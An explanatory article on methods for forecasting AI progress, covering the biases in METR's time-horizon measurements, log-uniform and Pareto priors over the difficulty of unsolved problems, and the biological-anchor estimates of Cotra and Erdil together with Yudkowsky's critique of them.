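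A forecaster who wants a growth rate should compare models on the same tasks. Going from the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to those 27 hours is little more than one doubling in nine months, when a doubling time of 3.6 months implies two and a half. The most likely explanation is that the two estimates come from different tasks. The old set had so few long tasks that, as Cotra notes, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

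### Tasks that nobody has finished

Measuring difficulty in human working time requires timing people on the tasks, which gets harder as the tasks get longer. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the attempts in METR's first study combined. Many of these new attempts would also fail and so give no completion time.

When METR has no usable measurement of how long a task takes people, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help, or uses the time of someone who tried the task while checking it for errors. METR did this for 21 tasks in the first study. Fithian reports that it did so for 29% of the revised set, mostly the tasks that matter for the newest models. In the revised set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in the original set. Newsroom America describes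 the tasks added in November as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the earlier ones.

METR checked researchers' time estimates against tasks that people later completed. It estimates that about 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled 16 hours could easily take four hours or 64. One person's measured time is not much more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of three, but METR estimates that the mean of four successful times would be within a factor of about 1.6 in 80% of cases. The check leaves out tasks that nobody has finished, and guesses about those may well be worse.

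Errors of this kind make horizons too long at the top of the scale, because any list of the longest tasks will include some that are there only because someone overestimated their length. A model that solves these gets credit for more hours than it deserves. METR tried two corrections. The first was to count every task above eight hours as exactly eight hours, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. For the second, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested that removing the error would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

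Leaving out people's failed attempts has the opposite effect, making the time estimates too short. If three people finish a task in six hours and a fourth gives up after ten, six hours is too short for a typical person. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed attempts and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. The two biases are similar in size, so they might roughly cancel, but nobody has shown that they do.

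### What moves when the analysis changes

METR treats its human times as exact. ErnestScribbler's main aim was to carry the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, and doing so widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. If the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

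Logarithms explain most of that contrast. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon should also be 2.3 times as long. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues had already made a similar point about the choice of tasks. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how difficult they are for models, and a set that happens to contain easy ones lengthens every model's horizon. The researchers were therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

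An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task does change the slope. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, so that one-hour tasks are labelled correctly but a task labelled 16 hours would take an ordinary professional 32. If a model series seemed to go from a one-hour horizon to a 16-hour one in 16 months, it would really have reached 32 hours. That is five doublings instead of four, so the doubling time would be 3.2 months, not four. ErnestScribbler says this is the one bias that can't be tested with the public data, and has asked METR for the data needed.

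Something like this may already have happened on another benchmark. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs with estimated human times, and found that models' horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the time estimates for the easier repairs were too low. If so, the weaker models' horizons were underestimated, which made growth look faster than it was.

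Fithian tested a different assumption of METR's curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with one that could bend, estimated a separate difficulty for each task, and checked the predictions on families of tasks not used in the fit. The more flexible version did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all, which is why the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was so easy.

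The choice of curve matters most for six models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. It made almost no difference for the strongest models. Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model that isn't measured in minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, so METR's chart may be a good record of how fast ability has grown even where its values in minutes are wrong. Fithian doesn't dispute the exponential trend, but sees no reason why much longer tasks should follow the same relationship.

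The main weakness of time-horizon estimates for the newest models is that so few tasks are long enough to challenge them. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that anyone can look up, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing a handful of RE-Bench problems caused nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the model is simply good at that kind of optimisation problem. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the same model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of ten. Moss also found that four different growth curves fit the revised data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

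Other researchers have measured the doubling time without relying on METR's timings for every task. BRIDGE infers how long tasks would take people from AI models' results, assuming that tasks few models solve are probably long. It found a doubling time of about six months. Model results show only the relative difficulty of tasks, so BRIDGE still needs some tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems, asked language models to estimate the human times, and found a doubling time of roughly five months between June 2023 and February 2026. The fairest comparison is with METR's trend since 2023, which has a doubling time of 4.3 months.

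The slope of the trend is more certain than its level, but it still varies between estimates. Errors in the human times barely affect it, but the January change of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Excluding SWE-bench Verified, whose labels are suspect, recent estimates of the doubling time range from about three months, for METR's revised tasks since 2024, to six months. All of them show exponential growth, at rates from fourfold to about seventeenfold a year.

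### What the errors do to a forecast

The waiting time for a task of length L is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(L / h)

where log₂ counts the doublings between the current horizon h and L. From a horizon of ten hours to a task of 80 hours is three doublings, which take about 11 months at 3.6 months each and 18 months at six months each. From ten hours to 640 hours is six doublings, and the same two rates give 22 months and three years.

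If the horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, the forecaster has to add 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that delays the date by a little over four months, whether the task is 80 hours long or 640. A wrong doubling time shifts the date more the further ahead the task is, by seven months for the 80-hour task and more than 14 for the 640-hour one. Uncertainty about the current horizon therefore matters more than uncertainty about the doubling time when forecasting the next doubling or two, but much less when forecasting a distant task.

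All this assumes the task resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear test of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on how AI performs in their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used horizons converted from Epoch AI's index, not METR's direct measurements, and METR's figures are weakest at the 80% success rate. Even so, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, far more than any of the corrections to METR's analysis could explain.

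Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. Four months is too short to establish a different growth rate. If the difference lasts, METR's doubling time will hold for well-specified software tasks, but forecasts about AI research will need a longer one. If real research work instead lags METR's tasks by a constant five doublings, forecasters can keep METR's doubling time and add a year and a half to their dates.

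## Spreading probability over orders of magnitude

A forecaster can turn a doubling time into a date only when models already have a measurable time horizon on the kind of task being forecast. For a distant task, the forecaster may know little more than how much effort people have put into it without success. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a way to get a probability from that one figure. The forecaster spreads probability over every plausible amount of effort the task could require, rather than guessing a single amount.

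He had in mind problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling a mathematical conjecture or creating a superintelligent machine. Proofreading a long book is different, because the first few pages show how long the rest will take. Splitting a research question into parts doesn't make it as easy to estimate, because one part may contain nearly all the difficulty.

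### The log-uniform model

The model gives each problem a fixed cost D. Any spending below D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. The forecaster doesn't know D, so gives it a log-uniform prior that runs from a lowest plausible cost a to a highest plausible cost b. Before work starts, the chance that a budget of x is enough is

ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

This is the share of the range, on a logarithmic scale, that x covers. Once people have spent z without success, D must be above z. The forecaster cuts off everything below z and scales up the rest so that it adds to 100%. The chance that increasing total spending from z to x solves the problem is then

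ln(x/z) / ln(b/z)

The lowest plausible cost has dropped out, so a forecaster who joins partway through needs only the spending so far and the ceiling.

Suppose developers have spent $1 billion on a task that could cost up to $1 trillion. The ceiling is about ten doublings away, so the next doubling has a 10% chance of success. If they reach $100 billion without success, only 3.3 doublings remain, and the next one has a 30% chance.

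| Spent without success | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance that the next $1 billion succeeds | Median total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 10% | $32 billion |
| $10 billion | 15% | 2.1% | $100 billion |
| $100 billion | 30% | 0.4% | $316 billion |
| $500 billion | 100% | 0.3% | $707 billion |

Failure raises the estimated chance that the next doubling of spending will succeed, but it also suggests that the task is harder. Between the first row and the third, the likely total cost rises tenfold, and the next billion dollars becomes much less likely to succeed.

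The certainty in the last row comes entirely from the assumed ceiling. Cotton-Barratt intended the model for people who don't know the order of magnitude of the cost, which he defines roughly as giving no tenfold range more than a 30% chance. The example slightly exceeds that limit from the start, since it gives each of three tenfold ranges a one-third chance. After $100 billion has been spent, all the probability is in one tenfold range, so the example's 30% figure is less reliable than its 10% figure.

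### Leaving out the ceiling

A forecaster with no idea of the highest plausible cost can use a Pareto distribution instead. It comes from requiring that beliefs about the cost not depend on any particular scale, so that switching from dollars to yen, for example, makes no difference. After spending of z has failed, the chance that raising the total to x will succeed is

1 − (z/x)^α

When spending doubles, z/x is always one half, so the chance of success is the same however much people have already spent. With α at about 0.15, that chance is 10%, whether they have spent $1 billion or $100 billion. Starting from $1 billion, ten doublings bring spending to about $1 trillion. The chance of solving the problem by then is 65%, which leaves about one chance in three that it costs more.

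α is hard to choose. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved, but thinks most people would find a ceiling easier to judge.

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. They applied it to the time until people have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs, a point that could come well before AGI itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New Paper* quotes their conclusion that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median. Suppose that after 60 years of work the median remaining wait is another 60. A Pareto distribution then gives a 9% chance of success in the next six years, compared with less than half a percent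 for a bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years.

Something similar happens when AI models attempt benchmark problems repeatedly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that on any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole benchmark, failures can shrink much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, if enough problems have success rates near zero. If success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a share of 1/(k+1) of the problems would remain unsolved after k attempts, so each doubling of attempts would roughly halve that share. This shows how a wide spread of difficulties can produce Pareto-like returns, but it doesn't measure the resources needed to develop a better model, because the attempts only use computing to run an existing one.

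### Returns that grow with the logarithm of spending

Before work starts, the log-uniform model assigns the same chance of success to every doubling of total spending within its range. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds as much chance of success as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, although the second step costs 100 times as much. The expected return therefore grows with the logarithm of total spending, and the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

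If spending grows at a steady rate, an equal chance per doubling becomes an equal chance per year. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, developers will cross a thousandfold range in a little over four years.

Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole research field can show logarithmic returns in practice, not just in expectation. This happens if the field has about the same number of problems in each order of magnitude of difficulty, and harder problems aren't generally more valuable. Solving all the problems in the next order of magnitude then takes ten times as much work as solving those in the previous one, for about the same benefit. The pattern can fail to hold near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery is worth far more than the rest.

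In one of his simulations, researchers worked in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling total spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of further spending by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, which covered more orders of magnitude of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

The idea is older than Cotton-Barratt's model. He cites Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries were arriving at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Rescher inferred that returns were logarithmic.

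### Why a single best guess misleads

In the $1 billion example, the full distribution gives the second billion a 10% chance of success. A funder who treats the median cost of $32 billion as the actual cost will conclude that the second billion is useless, because it leaves the total $30 billion short. A funder whose best guess is $1.5 billion makes the opposite mistake and treats success as certain. The choice of best guess is also arbitrary, since the mean of the same distribution is about $145 billion.

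Cotton-Barratt uses the whole range to estimate what extra research is worth. An extra dollar brings the eventual solution forward slightly, by one dollar's share of a year's spending. If other funders don't change their plans and total spending grows steadily, the expected benefit per dollar is roughly

pB / (R ln(b/z))

Here B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches b. For nuclear fusion he guesses a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times the total so far. That comes to $22 of benefit per dollar.

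Because of the logarithm, even a large error in estimated difficulty has a limited effect on the result. If an even chance of success required 10,000 times as much spending instead of 100 times, the benefit would fall only by half, to $11, whereas a 100-fold error in the yearly benefit would change the result 100-fold. Cotton-Barratt therefore argues that uncertainty about difficulty matters less than it seems when choosing between problems, provided an easy solution is still plausible. The formula is no use for perpetual motion, which is probably impossible, or for sending people to other stars, which nobody could do soon on any budget.

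### When knowledge of the problem should override the model

Many tasks combine an unknown part with a predictable one. An AI project might need an algorithm nobody has found, plus a long safety trial with a known cost. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a predictable part that costs 1,000 units. The total must then be more than 1,000, and much of the probability can lie just above that figure. If the unknown part costs anywhere from one unit to a million, with equal probability for each order of magnitude, there is a 50% chance that it costs less than 1,000 and the total falls between 1,000 and 2,000. The next doubling, to 4,000, adds only eight percentage points. At much higher totals the predictable part hardly matters, and returns become logarithmic again.

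A known but slow method has the opposite effect. If people could certainly finish the task with 100,000 units of repetitive work, the only question is whether a quicker way exists. Most of the probability may then sit at 100,000, and a log-uniform range would spread it too thinly.

Cotton-Barratt has since given the COVID-19 vaccine as a case where the model would be plainly wrong. At the start of the pandemic, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing one. Under a log-uniform distribution starting at $1 million, success would have been as likely to come between $1 million and $2 million as between $100 billion and $200 billion. Yet $2 million clearly wouldn't pay for delivering doses to billions of people. Early work can still be valuable if it attracts later funding, but in this case far more money was obviously coming anyway.

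Forecasts of how long things last raise the same issue. With α set to 1, the Pareto formula matches a rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, which predicts how much longer something will last from its age alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises Gott's predictions and examines what prior information they assume. Such information matters because, for example, a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in the next hour however old it is, so its age doesn't help predict how long it will last.

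### What drives the answer

In the first example, when spending is $1 billion, raising the ceiling from $1 trillion to $1 quadrillion only lowers the next doubling's chance of success from 10% to 5%. After $100 billion has been spent without success, the same change lowers it from 30% to 7.5%, and a ceiling of $200 billion would make the next doubling certain to succeed. The ceiling therefore matters most when spending is close to it, which is when people most want to know whether to continue.

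*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) tries a log-uniform distribution over the computing needed to train AGI, whereas Erdil uses one for the search for algorithms. Davidson's range runs from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, with bounds taken from rough estimates of the computing done by brains and by evolution. He reserves a 20% chance that AGI needs more than this, which leaves 4% for each order of magnitude in the range. By 2020, developers had already covered the first two and a half orders of magnitude without producing AGI. The model gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and 29% if it costs $100 billion. Lowering the upper bound to 10³³ FLOP would raise the 15% to about 27%.

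Davidson's main method doesn't need a ceiling. It treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and lowers the estimate of that chance after each failure. The simplest version, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes an even chance of success in the first year. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next 16 is

16 / (1 + 64 + 16) = 20%

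Davidson rejects this because it gives a 50% chance of inventing AGI in 1956, which is absurd. He prefers a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which replaces the 1 in the formula with 299 and lowers the result to 4%. This is the Pareto formula with α equal to 1, as though 299 years of failure had come before 1956. The first-year chance matters more than any other input. A chance of 1 in 100 gives about 9%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%.

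The estimate also depends on which resource is used to measure effort. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researcher-years and 15% using training compute. The last two are higher because he expected those inputs to grow quickly. He counts a 1% increase in researcher-years or compute as one trial because he doesn't know the order of magnitude of the effort required, which is also why Cotton-Barratt uses a logarithmic scale.

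These percentages depend so much on judgment that they are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues value Davidson's approach mainly as a check on more detailed forecasts, which may share the same mistakes.

### Bad ideas and hard problems

Cotton-Barratt's model accounts for how much people have spent on a problem but not which approaches they tried. Failure might mean that the problem is hard, or that they chose a bad approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) works out how people should search when they don't know which of these is true. One example is an AI developer who doesn't know which model architecture will produce a new ability, or how large the model has to be.

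In Wu's model, a searcher has a fixed amount of effort available at any moment and can think up new approaches, each of which incurs a penalty. An approach is either valid or flawed, and flawed ones never work. Effort on a valid approach produces success at random, at a high rate if the problem is easy and a low rate if it is hard. The searcher tries to succeed soon while keeping the total penalty low.

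If the searcher knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on one approach for a set time, drop it, start another and never go back. When the difficulty is unknown, the best plan includes returning to abandoned approaches. In one of Wu's numerical examples, three quarters of approaches are valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and success comes twice as fast if it is easy. The searcher should work on the first approach until time 1.06, then on a second until 2.12, then split effort between the two until 2.25, and only then start a third. Before adding each new approach, the searcher has to put more effort into every existing one.

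Bayes' rule shows why, after two approaches have failed, returning to them for a while can be better than starting a new one. When the searcher first drops approach one, the chance that it is valid has fallen from 75% to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 60%. After approach two has failed for just as long, the chance that the problem is hard is 69%. A hard problem would partly explain approach one's failure, so the chance that approach one is valid rises again to 43%. Its expected rate of success still falls slightly, because success comes more slowly on a hard problem, but the expected rate for a new approach falls by much more.

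The searcher should also be surprisingly persistent. If hard problems are solvable, the best plan is to keep adding approaches indefinitely, even if the searcher would have refused to start on a problem known to be hard. After a very long failure, the most likely explanation is that all the approaches so far are flawed. Work on flawed approaches gives no evidence about the problem's difficulty, so the searcher's estimate of it moves back towards its starting value, and trying something new becomes worthwhile again. If hard problems are impossible, the searcher should eventually stop adding approaches.

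Wu's results come from theory, not from data on real research. The basic model assumes that no approach looks better than another in advance, which is rarely quite true of AI architectures. Wu notes that when approaches differ, returning to old ones can make sense even if the difficulty is known.

Incentives can also make a problem take longer to solve. Wu considers an entrepreneur who pays the full cost of thinking up new approaches but shares the reward with an investor. With a fixed share, the entrepreneur tries too few approaches and spends too long on each, so success tends to come later than it could have.

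The model's main lesson for forecasters is that the same amount of failed spending can be stronger or weaker evidence that a problem is hard. With the numbers from Wu's example, 2.12 units of failed effort on a single approach raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to only 57%, while the same effort split equally between two approaches raises it to 69%. A forecaster who sees $100 billion of failed spending should therefore ask how many approaches it paid for.

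## Estimating the cost from the human brain

A log-uniform estimate depends heavily on its ceiling, which for most unsolved problems is little more than a guess. Tasks that people can do in their heads are an exception. A brain does them with limited amounts of computing and experience, using a design that evolution found by trial and error. If a computer can carry out whatever computation a brain does, those amounts must be enough for some machine. This reasoning doesn't use AI scores, so it works just as well for a task on which every AI scores zero.

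But engineers may need far more than the brain's budget if they don't know the brain's methods, or less if they have better ones. Forecasters have disagreed for nearly forty years about how much the budget helps in either case.

### From the speed of a brain to a date

The simplest version compares computers and brains by speed. In the best-known example, which Erdil cites, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second. He then extended Moore's law, the trend of chips' computing power doubling roughly every two years, and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2029.

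The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same kind of estimate in 1988. He extrapolated from the computing done by the retina to the whole brain and got 10¹³ operations a second, a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, by about 2010. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, as Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but AI still did not match people.

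Computing power was growing so fast that a thousandfold error in the brain's speed would have moved Moravec's date by only about ten years. The bigger problem was that he left out what it would take to program or train the computer, which can't do anything until someone does. Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, points out that Moravec had little reason to include this. In 1988 programmers wrote most AI by hand, and nobody used thousands or billions of times as much computing to train a system as to run it. Kurzweil's date is still three years off and may turn out right, but that wouldn't show that brain speed was the right thing to measure.

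### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020) instead estimated the cost of training in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it.

Nobody knew how much computing that was, so she made six guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. Three of them differ only in a quantity called the horizon and share a row in the table.

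| Anchor | Assumed cost of training | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | about 10²⁴ |
| Neural network (short, medium and long horizon) | Training a network of roughly brain size with 2020 methods | about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
| Genome | Training a network that has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | within the neural network range |
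| Evolution | The computing that all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ |

The neural network anchors matter most because Cotra gave them 65% of the probability. She calculated the compute they imply in several steps, starting with how fast the brain computes. Her central estimate was 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She multiplied this by ten because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain's. The result was 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the work a model does in place of one second of human thought.

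Cotra next estimated the network's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 operations per parameter for each input. People read about four words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react, so Cotra thought that processing between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second would match human pace. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations a second per parameter. She settled on about 30, and dividing 10¹⁶ by 30 gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of connections between neurons in the brain.

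The cost of training is then

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how much more data a network needs as it gets bigger, so KP^α is the number of trials it needs to learn from. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of work it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

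Yudkowsky puts the number of trials for Cotra's brain-sized model at about 10¹³. With a horizon of 100 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 100 × 10¹³ = 10³¹ FLOP. With a horizon of a year, or about 30 million seconds, it takes roughly 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

The horizon length, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A long task doesn't always need a long horizon. For example, a customer-service call lasts several minutes, but a model can learn most of what it needs by predicting the next word of the conversation. But evolution may have shaped some human abilities through results that took years to show, and a model might need similarly slow feedback to learn them.

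In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated the cost of training such a model on harder tasks, where each try takes days, weeks or months of thinking. His estimate was around a million trillion dollars, which is far more than all the wealth in the world.

### From FLOP to a probability for each year

To turn these estimates into dates, Cotra estimated the largest training run anyone could afford in each future year. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending on the largest run would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

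In 2025 a dollar would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a $1 billion run would use 4 × 10²⁶. If algorithms had improved fourfold since 2020, that run would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 methods. After 2025, the three trends together multiply the largest run a developer can afford by about 2.5 a year, so it reaches 10³¹ FLOP around 2035. Reaching 10³⁸ takes more than twenty years longer, partly because spending hits its limit before then.

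For each year, Cotra estimated the probability that the affordable run would be big enough under each anchor, multiplied it by the anchor's weight, and added up the results. When the affordable run reaches 10³¹ FLOP, for example, the short-horizon anchor contributes about half its weight, because its median is about 10³¹ FLOP. The lifetime anchor contributes nearly all of its weight and the evolution anchor almost none. According to Epoch AI, the six anchors shared 90% of the probability, and the other 10% covered the possibility that all of them were much too low.

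*Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reports that the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. More aggressive settings moved the median to 2040, and more conservative ones to 2090. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

### Which inputs proved wrong

Most forecasters now expect human-level AI well before 2052. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces the difference to the inputs, relying on a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. Cotra's estimates of the price of computing and of spending were close. She didn't account for developers running training for longer, so her forecast of computing was somewhat too low. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, where she expected efficiency to rise about 30% each year and the measured figure was about 200%, or threefold.

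This error compounds. Over six years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about five, while tripling every year multiplies it by more than 700. If both rates lasted thirty years, the resulting efficiencies would differ by nearly eleven orders of magnitude, more than the gap between the short-horizon anchor and the evolution anchor.

Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less computing to match a leading 2012 system. That is a halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on improving a score in image recognition but had no such score for a system nobody had built. Her adjustment explains only about a third of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest was already in the study, since halving every 16 months is an efficiency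 gain of only 68% a year. Alexander thinks matching an old image classifier was an easy problem where most of the gains had already been made, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

Cotra's projection of spending may also prove wrong in the same direction. It doubles every two years, which is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's total spending on computing has been growing much faster than that, although the totals cover much more than each company's largest training run.

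When Crox put the measured figures into Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander remarks that this matches what people now expect. The match is weak support for the method, because 2030 hasn't arrived and current expectations could also be wrong.

Cotra's probability distribution was also too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that she had used single values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Her final distribution therefore reflected her uncertainty about how much computing AI would need, but not about how fast developers would get it. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

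The choice of anchors, which many critics attacked, mattered less. Alexander reports that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the dates, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. He also argues that METR's results rule out the shortest horizons, since they show that AI can already do tasks that take people hours, but this seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's horizon is the amount of work a model does for each piece of feedback in training, while METR's is the length of the tasks a trained model can do. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, which has about the shortest horizon possible, and the best of them can now finish some tasks that take people a day. This is mild evidence for the short-horizon anchor, though developers have since added training on longer tasks.

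### Erdil's four limits

In March 2025, Erdil used the brain purely as an upper limit. He argued that for any cognitive task people can do, the following should be enough to build a neural network that does it too:

- 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to run it, which is about what a brain performs.
- 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, which is about thirty years of brain activity.
- As much training data as a person takes in while growing up and learning.
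- A learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which developers can find with much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP of evolutionary search.

The size of the genome limits the size of the algorithm, because the genome has to contain the brain's learning rules. Thermodynamics limits the search by restricting how much useful computation could have happened during evolution.

By 2025 developers could supply enough computing power and data for most tasks. The largest training runs had passed 10²⁴ FLOP about two years earlier. Since AI still couldn't do everything people can, Erdil concluded that developers lacked a good enough algorithm. The difficulty of human-level AI then depends on the cost of finding one, unless engineers can copy an actual brain.

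Erdil gave the computing needed for human-level AI a log-uniform prior, running from the amount developers had already used up to 10⁴⁵ FLOP. He thought they had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and that the total would grow about a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. The prior spans 19 orders of magnitude if it starts at 10²⁶ and 15 if it starts at 10³⁰, so the chance of success by then is 3/19 (16%) or 3/15 (20%). Erdil halved the 20% figure in case the model was wrong, which left a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

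The ceiling affects this result more than anything else does:

| Computing used so far | Ceiling of 10⁴⁵ | Ceiling of 10⁴¹ | Ceiling of 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16% | 20% | 33% |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 20% | 27% | 60% |

The middle column uses Cotra's figure for evolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests a slightly lower one, 1.8 × 10⁴⁰, based on a thermodynamic calculation. Even forecasters who start from evolution can differ by nearly five orders of magnitude. A ceiling of 10³⁵ would suit someone who thinks researchers search at least ten billion times more efficiently than Erdil's limit on evolution implies.

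That is less extreme than it sounds, because Erdil himself thinks the true probability is well above 10%, though he doesn't say how far above. His prior gives the orders of magnitude just below 10⁴⁵ FLOP the same probability as all the others, even though he says *much* less than 10⁴⁵ should be enough. He also expects developers to make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the model, which evolution couldn't do to the same extent.

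A more serious weakness is that the calculation ignores partial success. By December 2026, 21 months after Erdil wrote, cumulative computing should have grown by about 0.9 orders of magnitude if it was on track for the thousandfold rise he assumed. A forecaster who repeats the calculation then, with human-level AI still not achieved, gets a 12–15% chance of it in the rest of the decade, down from 16–20%. Over nearly the same period, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from under two hours to 27 hours. Most people would take that as a sign that human-level AI was getting closer, but Erdil's model counts an algorithm that falls just short as a complete failure. His calculation is therefore most useful for tasks on which there is no partial progress to measure.

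### Yudkowsky's case against dating AI from biology

Erdil's sum assumes that developers and evolution use the same resource for the same kind of search. Yudkowsky had attacked that assumption in a December 2021 essay. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use power too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only looks reasonable because nobody knows in detail how either of them turns it into intelligence.

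In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, so a more careful estimate of the brain's speed doesn't bring them any closer to a date.

Cotra did include a rate of algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady reduction in the computing needed could represent the effect of new ideas. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program of 2016. If better algorithms had only halved the computing needed every two to three years, the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much computing. But researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, so extra computing wouldn't have helped them much.

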